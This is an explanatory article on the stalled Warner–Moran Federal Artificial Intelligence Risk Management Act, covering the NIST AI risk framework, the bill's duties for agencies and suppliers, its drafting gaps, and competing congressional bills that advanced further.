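# The Warner–Moran Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act and why it stalled

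## The NIST framework and the gap the bill was meant to fill

The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023 was a US Senate bill that would have required federal agencies to use a government guide to managing the risks of AI, which had been optional. It never became law. Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, introduced it as S. 3205 on November 2, 2023, with Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as the only original cosponsor (Congressional Record, 2023). Many people still put Warner's name first when they refer to the bill. Each senator's office put its own senator first in the title of its announcement, though most of the text was the same (Office of Senator Jerry Moran, *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government*, 2023; Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Sens. Warner, Moran Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines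 for Federal Government*, 2023). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led House versions in January 2024 and May 2026.

The guide is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework ("the framework"), written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a standards agency within the Commerce Department and has no general power to regulate.

### Where the framework came from and what is in it

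The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense authorization act, gave NIST's director two years to work on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", in the current wording of *Title 15* of the U.S. Code. The framework had to include practices for building trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks, common definitions of terms such as explainability and fairness, and case studies. NIST could not use it to require particular technology products. Congress had therefore chosen to make the framework voluntary, and Moran and Warner were asking it to reconsider that choice for federal agencies.

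NIST took public comments, held three workshops and circulated two drafts, a process of 18 months according to MeriTalk's *NIST Unveils AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, a news report on the launch. It published the first version in January 2023. Risk, in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. A trustworthy AI system has seven characteristics:

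- It is valid and reliable: it does the job it is meant for, and goes on doing it under the expected conditions.
- It is safe, meaning that under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- It is secure and resilient, so that it withstands attacks and surprises, or at least fails gracefully.
- It is accountable and transparent. People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs.
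- It is explainable and interpretable: someone can say how it reached an output and what that output means.
- It is privacy-enhanced.
- It is fair, with harmful bias managed.

Validity and reliability are the basis for the other characteristics. The characteristics can also conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST gives no formula for resolving such conflicts and no passing score for any characteristic, leaving both to human judgment in context.

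The working part of the framework consists of four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers the organization's policies and lines of responsibility, and it applies across the other three. Map covers working out what a system is for and whom it might affect, measure covers testing it, and manage covers deciding what to do about the results. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome and leaves the method open. NIST cautions that they are not a checklist, and users may choose the ones that suit their needs and resources.

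### One system taken through the four functions

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits buys a tool that scores every claim for signs of fraud and holds the high-scoring ones until an investigator reviews them.

Under *govern*, the agency adds the tool to an inventory of its AI systems, trains the staff who will work with it, and makes its senior executives responsible for decisions about the risks. Because an outside vendor built the tool, the agency also needs a policy on third-party software and a fallback in case the vendor's system fails.

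Under *map*, officials write down the tool's purpose, the laws that apply and the people it could hurt. Claimants are the most exposed, though they never use the software, and some of them need the payment for rent. NIST counts the non-monetary costs of errors, so the analysis should include wrongly held payments as well as the money saved. The officials also set out how far an investigator may rely on a score. By the end they should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

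Under *measure*, testers run the tool on claims like those it will process. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the tool flags 900 of them along with 5% of the honest ones. Its vendor could truthfully advertise that it catches 90% of fraud, but 4,950 honest claimants would have their payments held, more than five for every fraud caught. The testers check for bias by comparing error rates across groups of claimants, and they record what they could not measure. People who did not build the tool take part in regular reassessments. Claimants get a way to report problems and appeal.

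Under *manage*, the agency decides what to do with these results. It could raise the score at which the tool holds a payment, or keep paying while the investigator reviews the case. It could also drop the tool and go back to random audits, since NIST lists non-AI alternatives among the things to consider. If it goes ahead, it monitors the tool, keeps a way to override it or switch it off, and tells the people affected when something goes wrong.

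NIST states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organization is ready to bear, so the framework cannot settle whether 4,950 held payments are too many. Two agencies could run the same tool, get the same numbers and reach opposite decisions, and both would have used the framework properly. This is fine for a guide but awkward for a legal duty. An inspector could check whether an agency did and documented the mapping and testing, but would find it much harder to show that the agency decided wrongly.

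NIST's partial answer is the profile, a version of the framework adapted to one setting or use, such as hiring or fair housing. An organization describes its current practice in one profile and its goal in another, then works on the difference. A profile for benefit claims could state how many wrongly held payments an agency will tolerate. But NIST prescribes no template for profiles either, and the 2023 bill would have added minimum requirements for them.

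### What "voluntary" meant for agencies, and how that can change

The NIST framework was voluntary and added no legal obligations, so in 2023 a federal agency could apply all 72 of its subcategories, a handful or none. Agencies still had to obey the laws on privacy, discrimination and information security, and NIST designed the framework to work alongside any applicable law.

Some practitioners liked that the framework was voluntary. AIwire (2023) reported at the launch that the framework did not have the force of law "and likely never will". Andrew Burt, a lawyer who co-founded the firm BNH.ai, told the outlet that being voluntary was part of the framework's advantage, and he expected it to set the standard anyway.

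A voluntary guide can become binding on agencies through a statute, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) under the president's authority, or procurement regulations. These differ mostly in how hard they are to adopt and to reverse.

A White House directive is the quickest way to require agencies to use a NIST framework. It can come from OMB, the White House office whose memoranda direct how agencies operate, or from the president personally. *Executive Order 13800* (Trump, 2017) set a precedent with NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework. It directed each agency head to use the framework, "effective immediately", and to report within 90 days on the risks the agency had accepted and its plan for putting the framework into practice. MeriTalk described the framework as "previously voluntary" and quoted Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, as saying that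 agencies would now "practice what we preach". The order made the framework mandatory in one sentence, and Moran and Warner wanted a statute to impose a similar requirement for AI.

Such orders are also the easiest to undo. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, that a later president can generally revoke or modify any earlier order. Congress can write an order into law or, if the order rests on power Congress delegated, cancel its legal effect. An OMB memorandum is at least as easy to undo, since OMB can replace it with another. People outside the government also have little power to enforce either one. Trump's 2017 order, for example, stated that it created no right enforceable in court against the government.

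Procurement regulations are more durable. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council writes the government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which reach vendors through clauses in their contracts. The council normally has to publish a proposed change and take comments before adopting it, and repeal normally takes the same steps. But the council's members are executive branch officials, so a determined administration can rewrite the rules without going to Congress. Purchasing rules also don't cover systems that an agency's own staff build.

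A statute lasts longest because Congress can repeal or amend it only by passing another one, with the president's signature or over a veto. A president who disliked the duty could enforce it half-heartedly but could not cancel it. The 2023 bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* (2023), would have used all three routes, with a statute requiring OMB to issue guidance and the council to write regulations. A later administration could have rewritten both, but it would have had to keep some version of each.

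Even if the bill had passed, the executive branch could have changed what it required of agencies. The bill's definition covered NIST's 2023 document "or any successor document", and NIST is part of the executive branch. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST is working on a revised version. Under the bill, agencies would have had to follow the new version once it replaced the old one.

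A statute is durable, but enacting one takes several steps. When a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to a committee, which for S. 3205 was the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The committee can then hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The full Senate votes next, the House must pass the same text, and the president must sign it. The process can be fairly fast. According to LegiList, a site that tracks legislation, another bill reached the same committee on June 21, 2023, won its approval on October 25, and passed the Senate on December 4 without a recorded vote. If a bill has not become law when the two-year Congress ends, it expires and its sponsors have to start over. Moran and Warner introduced theirs in the 118th Congress, which ended in January 2025. Members sometimes avoid the wait by attaching a bill to one that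 is likely to pass, such as the defense authorization act, which is how Congress ordered the framework.

### The sponsors' case

Moran and Warner argued that federal agencies should apply the NIST guidelines that private companies were already using, which Moran called "sensible" in the press release. Moran thought AI could make government more efficient but called it "naïve" to ignore the risks, citing data privacy and the difficulty of verifying AI-generated data. Warner emphasized governance, saying that any AI in use should be fit for its purpose, tested extensively and monitored for as long as it runs.

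A one-page summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner also lists the dangers of opaque decisions, which make it hard to hold anyone accountable, and of inaccurate data that lead to bad outcomes. It notes that many agencies were already using AI for work ranging from cybersecurity to scientific research, and no rule required them to use the framework.

That last point was correct when the bill was introduced, but the gap was already narrowing. FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill would require federal agencies to use AI risk framework* mentioned that OMB had released draft AI guidance for agencies.

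The claim about private firms is harder to judge because neither senator put a number on it. Some companies did vouch for the framework. Workday, a business software company, called itself an early adopter of the framework when it endorsed the bill. Bhavin Shah, the chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, later told a House hearing that NIST's guidelines contained "a lot of recommendations that we actually follow", as News From The States reported. But companies can choose which parts of a voluntary guide to follow, so their experience is weaker evidence of how an agency would fare if it had to use the whole framework.

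The sponsors also offered no evidence that the framework had made any AI system safer. They had little to offer, because the framework was nine months old and NIST had left working out how to measure its effectiveness for later.

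## What the bill would have required, step by step

S. 3205 would have made the framework mandatory in three steps. NIST would write guidance on how agencies should use the framework, OMB would order agencies to follow that guidance, and the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council would then write matching purchasing rules. The bill also dealt with hiring AI experts and standards for testing the AI that agencies buy. It covered every agency in the executive branch, including government corporations, but not Congress, the courts or the states.

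The Government Publishing Office's text of S. 3205 is nearly word for word the same as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2024* (2024), which Lieu introduced ten weeks later. Both bills contain the same duties and deadlines, and both would have had NIST advise agencies on "risks to people and the plant", presumably a misprint for "planet".

### From NIST's guidance to agency policy

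NIST would have had one year from enactment to issue its guidance. The guidance would have had to offer practices and tools for developing, buying and using AI, specify cybersecurity measures, recommend training for agencies that buy AI, and set minimum requirements for developing profiles. NIST would also have had to write standards for suppliers and profiles for small businesses.

NIST wrote the framework as guidance, not as a set of requirements. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a Center for Security and Emerging Technology brief that cites the bill, Schoemaker (2024) argued that NIST would need to revise the framework or write a new standards document before anyone could require agencies and suppliers to follow it. The bill took roughly the second approach but left nearly all of the content to NIST.

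Through its minimum requirements, NIST could have required any profile for the benefits agency's fraud-scoring tool to state a limit on wrongly held payments. NIST would have had trouble setting that limit itself, because the bill defines a profile as based partly on the user's own "risk tolerance". Agencies could still have set different limits. Each might have had to put its limit in writing, but this is uncertain because no provision expressly orders agencies to write profiles.

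Within 180 days of NIST's guidance, OMB would have had to issue its own, requiring agencies to incorporate both the framework and NIST's guidance into how they manage AI risk. OMB would also have had to supply a template with recommended procedures.

Under a separate clause, each agency head "shall conform any policy, principle, practice, procedure, or guideline" on AI to the framework and to OMB's guidance. The clause covers AI systems from design through evaluation, whether the agency buys them or builds them itself. Using NIST's playbook, a companion document to the framework, would have been optional.

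The clause requiring agencies to conform to the framework has no deadline. Read literally, it would have applied from the day of enactment, before NIST or OMB had explained how to comply. The more natural reading is that agencies would have waited for OMB, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by adding a date.

### What suppliers would have had to do

Suppliers would have had to attest that they met NIST's standards before an agency could buy AI from them. This was the bill's most demanding requirement for companies, but the one-page summary from Senator Warner's office omits it.

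The bill made no exception for small purchases or low-risk products, and it used a broad definition of AI from the 2020 law. That definition, which the law firm Mayer Brown reproduced in *Bills in US Congress Would Require Federal Agencies and Vendors to Implement* (2024), covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to meet goals that people set. A company selling an email-sorting tool would probably have had to attest, as would the seller of the fraud-scoring tool. But NIST could have asked less of the email company, because the bill required it to tailor the standards to risks that could endanger people and the planet.

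The standards would also have had to be consistent with Circular A-119, in which OMB (2020) directs agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards. These come from standards bodies with open membership, a balance of interests and a process for appeals. An agency may use a standard the government wrote for itself if no suitable consensus standard exists, or if using a consensus standard would be unlawful or impractical. NIST would therefore have had to look for existing standards before writing its own.

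An attestation is easy to collect but may not mean much. Schoemaker describes how the Defense Department first let its suppliers vouch for their own cybersecurity. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were missing many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers, 70% claimed to comply on the basis of a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. The survey came from CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and so has an interest in finding gaps, but the audit also found contractors falling short. AI attestations could easily have been even less reliable, because an auditor can check whether a company has installed a particular security control, whereas many of the framework's outcomes are matters of judgment.

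Outside assessments cost more than self-assessments. Schoemaker cites Defense Department estimates of about $14,300 a year for a company to assess itself and $37,000 for an assessment with certification. Neither figure includes the cost of putting the security controls in place.

Costs like these were the main business concern raised by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that analyzed the bill in February 2024. Its *Cybersecurity Score* (2024) rated the bill "cyber positive" and listed supplier attestation as one of the bill's improvements. But the full analysis, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023/2024* (2024), warned that smaller vendors might lack the resources to comply and so be unable to compete with larger ones.

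The bill partly addressed this with its small-business profiles. A ten-person company could have started from a version of the framework that NIST had already adapted to firms its size, saving some consulting fees. It would still have had to meet the standards and attest to them, because the bill gave small firms no exemption or extra time. NIST could have eased the standards themselves, since under Circular A-119 agencies should consider whether small and medium-sized firms can comply.

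The bill would also have required the Administrator of Federal Procurement Policy, an OMB official, to draft contract language for agencies to use with suppliers. This language would have required suppliers "to adhere to certain actions that are consistent with the framework". Mayer Brown and R Street both pointed out that the bill does not specify these actions.

The draft language also had to require "appropriate access to data, models, and parameters" for testing the product, which would have let agencies check attestations. The benefits agency's testers, for example, could have examined the fraud-scoring model and the data behind it instead of relying on the vendor's claim to catch 90% of fraud. NIST's director would have defined the access, and therefore how much the testers could see.

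The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council would have written the binding rules. Within a year of OMB's guidance, it would have had to issue regulations on acquiring AI, including "risk-based compliance with the framework", and clauses for solicitations and contracts that referred to those requirements and to the framework. The clauses would not have had to include the right of access, which appears only in the provision on draft language, and that provision has no deadline.

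A statute would have protected the attestation requirement better than an OMB memorandum could. In 2022 OMB created a similar requirement for software security by memorandum. OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded it in January 2026, calling the process "unproven and burdensome" (*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, 2026). Agencies can still choose to use the attestation form. If S. 3205 had become law, OMB could not have made AI attestation optional in this way, but NIST could still have rewritten the standards so that almost any company could meet them.

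### Experts and testing standards

Within 180 days of enactment, OMB would have had to consult the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, and set up an initiative to provide agencies with AI expertise. The initiative would have recruited experts from several disciplines to help agencies, only at their request, develop, buy, use and assess AI tools. It would also have consulted existing teams such as the United States Digital Service.

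Separately, NIST would have had 90 days to review existing and forthcoming consensus standards for testing AI that agencies buy. It would then have had another 90 days to bring interested parties together to write new ones.

NIST would next have had to develop testing methods based on the group's standards, once the group finished them "or within 1 year, whichever is sooner". If the group took longer than a year, NIST would have had to base its methods on standards that did not exist yet. The bill also gives no start date for the year. Its 90-day limit, as written, applies to the whole list of tasks, including the one that allows a year. The drafters presumably meant it to cover only the first meeting.

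NIST would also have had to "establish the resources" for testing, "monitor and review all" testing of AI acquisitions, and advise agency heads on the risks. But the bill does not expressly require agencies to test a product before buying it. The closest requirement is to conform to the framework, whose measure function covers testing.

### The timetable

Suppose the bill had become law on January 1, 2025. If everyone had used all the time available, the schedule would have been:

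| Duty | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| NIST reviews testing standards | 90 days after enactment | April 1, 2025 |
| OMB sets up the expert initiative | 180 days after enactment | June 30, 2025 |
| NIST convenes a group to write testing standards | 90 days after the review | June 30, 2025 |
| NIST issues its guidance | 1 year after enactment | January 1, 2026 |
| Comptroller General studies the framework's impact | 1 year after enactment | January 1, 2026 |
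| OMB first reports to Congress on compliance | 1 year after enactment | January 1, 2026 |
| OMB issues its guidance | 180 days after NIST's guidance | June 30, 2026 |
| Council issues procurement regulations | 1 year after OMB's guidance | June 30, 2027 |
| OMB reports to Congress again | 3 years after the first report | January 1, 2029 |

The full set of rules could therefore have taken two and a half years to arrive. The bill counts OMB's 180 days from NIST's guidance, and the council's year from OMB's guidance. R Street counted both deadlines from enactment, and Mayer Brown did the same for the procurement regulations, so both expected the full set much sooner. R Street's reading would have made OMB's guidance due on June 30, 2025, six months before the NIST guidance it had to incorporate.

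Each deadline depended on the previous document, so delays would have added up. If NIST had been six months late, OMB's deadline would have moved to the end of 2026 and the council's to the end of 2027, without either being late.

The bill is also unclear about when attestation would have begun. The requirement is part of the description of NIST's standards, so it could have applied as soon as those standards existed, in January 2026. The regulations giving contracting officers their standard clauses might have come 18 months later. An agency buying AI in between would have had to decide for itself whether it needed an attestation, and in what form.

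The two reviews of the bill's effects were badly timed. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would have had to study how applying the framework affected agencies' use of AI. OMB would have had to report on how well agencies were implementing it. Both reviews were due on January 1, 2026, which was also the deadline for NIST's guidance and six months before the deadline for OMB's.

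The bill ordered only one study from the Comptroller General, whose reviewers could have given Congress a useful baseline by looking at agencies already using the framework voluntarily. After that, the only regular evidence the bill guaranteed Congress would have been OMB's reports, which could be three years apart. OMB would also have been assessing the results of its own guidance. This was a weakness because the bill's sponsors had no evidence yet that the framework made AI systems safer. Moving the study to two years after OMB's guidance would have fixed much of this problem.

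### Enforcement and money

The bill sets no penalty for an agency that ignores the framework or misses a deadline. R Street noted this and suggested that enforcement might fall to the offices that buy AI. Those offices could have refused to buy from a supplier that had not attested, but they would have had no control over tools built by an agency's own staff. The main pressure there would have come from OMB and from Congress, which could respond to a bad report with hearings or budget cuts.

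The bill would have been stricter with suppliers than with agencies. A company that did not attest could not have sold AI to an agency, and one that knowingly attested falsely would have risked prosecution under existing laws against defrauding the government.

The bill also authorized no money. Until Congress provided some, NIST and OMB would have had to pay for the new work out of their existing budgets. NIST had little to spare. Its director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee in May 2024 that a reduced budget had forced the agency to freeze hiring and cut back some programs (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). A March 2026 draft of Lieu's later bill made NIST's study of testing standards conditional on Congress funding it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*).

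The lack of money matters most for the requirement that NIST "monitor and review all" testing of AI acquisitions. Schoemaker cites a figure of $3.3 billion for federal AI contracts awarded in 2022, and the bill made no exception for inexpensive or low-risk acquisitions. NIST might have met the requirement by collecting summaries of test results, but it would have needed a large new staff to examine each test properly.

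Even the Defense Department, which had far more resources, scaled back its audit plans. It first proposed requiring outside audits for most of its suppliers, then cut the number from 221,286 to 78,085 after companies and agencies objected. Schoemaker concluded that the government should sort AI systems by risk and audit only those that could do the most harm. S. 3205 included a version of this idea in its "risk-based" procurement rules but did not apply it to NIST's monitoring.

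### Successor documents and national security systems

The drafters had a good reason to include "any successor document" in the definition of the framework, because without those words agencies might have had to follow a 2023 text until Congress amended the law, however much AI changed. But the definition doesn't say what a successor must keep, so a later administration could have had NIST publish a much thinner framework. The 2020 law offered some protection by listing what the framework must include, but NIST could have covered that list in a few pages. The sponsors could have kept the flexibility and limited the risk by requiring any successor to retain certain practices, such as testing a system before use.

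The bill also exempts national security systems. NIST's *national security system* glossary entry defines these as systems that involve intelligence work, codes and ciphers related to national security, the command of military forces, or weapons, and those critical to military or intelligence missions. Routine administrative systems such as payroll do not count, so the Defense Department would have had to apply the framework to much of its office software.

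R Street objected to what it called a blanket exception. It argued that systems handling sensitive or classified information were poor candidates for a waiver, and recommended that national security agencies at least face an internal audit or compliance requirement. The exception would have freed these systems from the most important duties, including agency conformity, supplier attestation and the access terms.

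The exception for national security systems covered only subsection (b) of the section. The clause reads "Nothing in this subsection shall apply to a national security system", and subsection (b) does not contain the procurement regulations or NIST's testing work. As written, the council's rules on "risk-based compliance with the framework" would have applied to the purchase of an AI system for guiding missiles, and NIST would have had to monitor the testing of that system. The council might have written its own exception. The sponsors may well have intended a complete exception, but the clause would then have needed to say "section" instead of "subsection".

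## Support, criticism and the halt in committee, 2023 to 2025

Congress never dealt with these drafting problems, because no committee took the bill up. S. 3205 and its House companion each went to committee on the day of introduction and stayed there until the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The bill had well-known supporters, and several other bills on how agencies use AI got further during the same period.

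### Who supported the bill

Senator Jerry Moran's office announced the bill with statements from seven supporters. Four were companies: Microsoft, Workday, the login software maker Okta, and Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models. The others were the Enterprise Cloud Coalition, a trade group; IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers; and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

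Microsoft, Workday and Okta supported the bill although its attestation requirement would have applied to them. Microsoft is one of the federal government's main software suppliers, and Workday and Okta also market their products to agencies. Workday had already adopted the framework, and its vice president of public policy, Chandler Morse, hoped that federal buying power would "send an important message to the private sector". A large vendor may also find it cheaper to meet one standard for all agencies than a different set of demands from each. Another possible motive, though none of the companies gave it as a reason, is that large vendors would have gained an advantage if small ones struggled to comply, as R Street warned they might.

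Microsoft's statement was the vaguest. Fred Humphries, who handled its relations with the US government, praised the idea of using a widely recognized framework and said he looked forward to working with the sponsors, but he mentioned no specific provision, such as supplier attestation. Michael Clauser, Okta's head of federal affairs, was more definite, saying the bill would put legislative authority behind the approach of President Biden's recent executive order on AI.

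IEEE-USA had a different interest in the bill, which favored technical standards from bodies like its parent, IEEE. Russell Harrison, IEEE-USA's managing director, said that standards like IEEE's would give agencies "a useful checklist". NIST had cautioned against treating its framework as a checklist, so Harrison seems to have expected the bill to produce something more definite than NIST had written.

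Narayanan made the most specific case, arguing that agencies struggle to buy AI well because it is complex to evaluate and they often lack the expertise, yet they use it for decisions with serious consequences. The bill addressed the lack of expertise with its expert initiative and the difficulty of evaluation with its testing standards, but it did not fund either.

Lieu introduced the House version with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and two Republicans, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Marcus Molinaro of New York. In the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu, Nunn, Beyer and Molinaro Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2024), Nunn stressed protecting Americans' data, and Molinaro wanted to close gaps in cybersecurity. The announcement lists the same seven supporters with almost the same statements, so the House bill brought no new endorsements.

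### Criticism and possible opponents

R Street criticized the bill but favored it overall. Neither R Street nor Axios, which reported on the House version the day before its introduction, named any organization that opposed the bill.

The lack of known opponents is only weak evidence that nobody opposed the bill. Sponsors don't advertise their opponents, and groups that dislike a bill often wait until a committee takes it up before they write letters or ask to testify. Lobbying disclosures would not settle the matter either, because lobbyists have to report the issues they worked on but not which side they took.

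### What happened in committee

The Senate referred S. 3205 to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on November 2, 2023. On January 10, 2024, the House referred Lieu's bill, H.R. 6936, to the Committee on Oversight and Accountability and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists no later action on either bill, and in January 2025 it listed the House bill as "Introduced - Dead".

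Neither bill had a markup, and their records show no hearing. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) normally estimates a bill's cost after a committee approves it, and neither bill reached that stage.

The double referral made the House bill harder to advance. It went to both Oversight and Science because Oversight handles the management of federal agencies and Science handles NIST. One committee can waive its jurisdiction to let a bill move faster, but the waiver has to be negotiated.

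The bills also gained almost no sponsors. After the Congress had ended, the American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, still listed Warner as the only cosponsor of S. 3205. H.R. 6936 gained one more cosponsor, Abigail Spanberger, a Virginia Democrat, for a total of four cosponsors. In all, seven of the 535 members of Congress sponsored or cosponsored one of the two bills.

Neither Moran nor Warner sat on the committee that had their bill. The chair largely controls what comes up at a markup, and only committee members can offer amendments there. Moran and Warner would therefore have had to persuade a committee member to try to add the text of S. 3205 to another AI bill.

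### The committee chair's own bill

The Senate committee was willing to work on AI. On the day Moran introduced S. 3205, it filed its report on a bill to train federal managers in AI, according to govinfo's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Leadership Training Act*. In September 2024 it reported the AI LEAD Act, which dealt with AI leadership in agencies. Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the committee, was the lead sponsor of both bills.

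Peters introduced a broader bill, the PREPARED for AI Act (S. 4495), on June 11, 2024, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. The committee approved it 50 days later, on July 31. By then, S. 3205 had been pending for almost nine months.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs voted 8–3 for the bill, according to its *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment (PREPARED)* (2024). Seven Democrats and Kyrsten Sinema, an independent, voted in favor. Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, voted against it, as did James Lankford and Rick Scott. The other four Republicans opposed it by proxy, which did not count toward the result. Tillis had made the bill bipartisan, but no Republican on the committee supported it. Moran's support for S. 3205 is similarly poor evidence of how the committee's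 Republicans would have voted on that bill.

The committee's report includes no dissenting statement explaining Paul's vote, so it is hard to say what the vote would have meant for S. 3205. If the Republicans disliked the burden on suppliers, they might have disliked S. 3205 even more, since it covered suppliers of every kind of AI. If they objected to the new officials and boards, or to the bill's bans on some uses, they might have found S. 3205 easier to accept.

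Republican opposition cannot explain why the committee never voted on S. 3205. The Democratic majority could have approved the bill without any Republican votes, as it did with S. 4495. More likely, Peters preferred to spend the committee's time on a bill of his own that covered much of the same ground. This is an inference from the timing and his control of the agenda as chair, and committees also pass over many bills for no particular reason.

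### How far Peters's bill overlapped with S. 3205

Peters's bill also used the NIST framework, but more narrowly. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, the rewritten text that Peters drew up for the committee, would have required agencies buying AI for a high-risk use to include a contract term making the system's developer and operator use the latest version of the framework.

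The benefits agency's fraud-scoring tool would probably have counted as high-risk, because the bad outcomes the bill covers include wrongly denying someone a payment. The email-sorting tool almost certainly would not have, but S. 3205 applied to both. Okta considered the framework useful for "low- and high-impact AI models alike".

The framework would have been less binding on agencies' own risk management. A council of agency AI officials would have written a common template that "may incorporate" best practices such as NIST's, whereas S. 3205 would have required every agency head to conform to the framework.

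In other ways, Peters's bill was stricter than S. 3205. Each agency would have needed a chief AI officer. It would also have had to evaluate high-risk systems before using them and monitor them afterward, whereas S. 3205 did not expressly require testing. Peters's bill would have barred agencies from using AI to read emotions from people's faces or to give them social scores. Its new contract terms would have applied one year after enactment, while the full set of rules under S. 3205 could have taken two and a half years.

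Peters had made concessions before the vote. The rewritten bill focused more on high-risk uses, added procedures to help small businesses compete, and called for a report on extremely low-risk uses. These changes addressed some of R Street's concerns about S. 3205 but won over no Republicans on the committee.

The committee also gave examples of harm, which Moran and Warner had not done in announcing their bill. In one, an immigration court denied asylum to an Afghan refugee after an AI tool translated the refugee's Pashto badly. In another, a drug-addiction model used in several states led doctors to refuse painkillers to patients in severe pain. Neither bill would have stopped the second harm unless a federal agency was using the model.

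CBO expected S. 4495 to cost $86 million from 2025 to 2029, with about $77 million for two pilot programs for buying and developing technology and $9 million for new policies and reports. Writing the policies in S. 3205 might have cost similarly little. But S. 3205 also required NIST to monitor and review all testing of AI acquisitions, and the cost of that can't be estimated from S. 4495.

### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

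The Senate Commerce Committee approved another AI bill, S. 3312, on the same day as Peters's bill, according to AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, had introduced it in November 2023 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and both sat on the committee. The bill had seven cosponsors, three of them Republicans.

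It overlapped less with S. 3205. The text that the U.S. Senate (2024) printed in December has one section on recommendations to agencies for managing the risks of high-impact AI and another on OMB's oversight of those recommendations. Other sections deal with transparency reports, certifying the most critical systems and educating consumers. Much of the bill therefore concerned AI outside the government, which S. 3205 reached only through federal suppliers.

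Thune was also far better placed than Moran to get a bill passed. He was the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, and in November 2024 Republican senators chose him as their next leader. The Senate still did not vote on S. 3312 before the Congress ended.

### The House Oversight Committee's alternative

Lieu's bill competed with a similar one in the House. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the Oversight Committee, introduced the Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act (H.R. 7532) on March 5, 2024. Its seven cosponsors included Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The committee approved it 36–3 two days later, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024).

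Comer's bill put OMB in charge. OMB's guidance would have had to be consistent with NIST's standards only "as appropriate", so OMB would have decided how much of the framework agencies had to follow. The bill's main tool was disclosure. An agency would have had to publish a charter for each AI system that was high-risk or used records about individuals. The charter would have named the official responsible and described the system's purpose, testing and data.

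This might have helped the people in the fraud-scoring example more than S. 3205. The agency would have had to set up a way to tell claimants when AI had influenced a decision about them, and offer them a review that did not depend on the AI. The NIST framework only recommends an appeals process.

Comer's bill also dealt better with two weaknesses in S. 3205. Each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, would have evaluated the agency's compliance every two years, so Congress would not have had to rely mainly on OMB's reports about its own policy. An agency could have skipped the public charter for a national security system only if it kept a complete nonpublic one, which is close to the internal check R Street wanted.

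The committee's report warns that AI rules which ignore existing law on federal information systems would cause confusion and overlapping requirements. The report does not mention S. 3205, but the warning applies to it. Comer's bill amended the existing law and repealed parts of two earlier AI statutes, while S. 3205 would have added a separate set of duties alongside them. This may help explain why the committee preferred its own version, although a chair may favor his own bill without a technical reason.

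The 36–3 vote shows that Republicans could support rules for agencies' use of AI, but they were not keen on federal AI policy in general. Two weeks later, one of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". Comer's bill, like Lieu's, had industry support. In *House Oversight's Federal AI Governance & Transparency Act Is Right Approach*, NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, called the bill "the right approach" but asked for changes.

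| Bill | Lead sponsor | Committee vote | Last recorded step | Main requirement for managing AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3205 | Moran, not on the committee | None | Referral, November 2, 2023 | All agencies conform to the framework; all AI suppliers attest to NIST's standards |
| H.R. 6936 | Lieu | None | Referral, January 10, 2024 | Same as S. 3205 |
| S. 4495 | Peters, committee chair | 8–3, July 31, 2024 | Senate calendar, December 16, 2024 | Contracts for high-risk uses require the framework |
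| S. 3312 | Thune, on the committee | Approved July 31, 2024 | Senate calendar, December 2024 | Recommendations to agencies on high-impact AI |
| H.R. 7532 | Comer, committee chair | 36–3, March 7, 2024 | House calendar, December 18, 2024 | OMB guidance follows NIST's standards "as appropriate" |

### The end of the Congress

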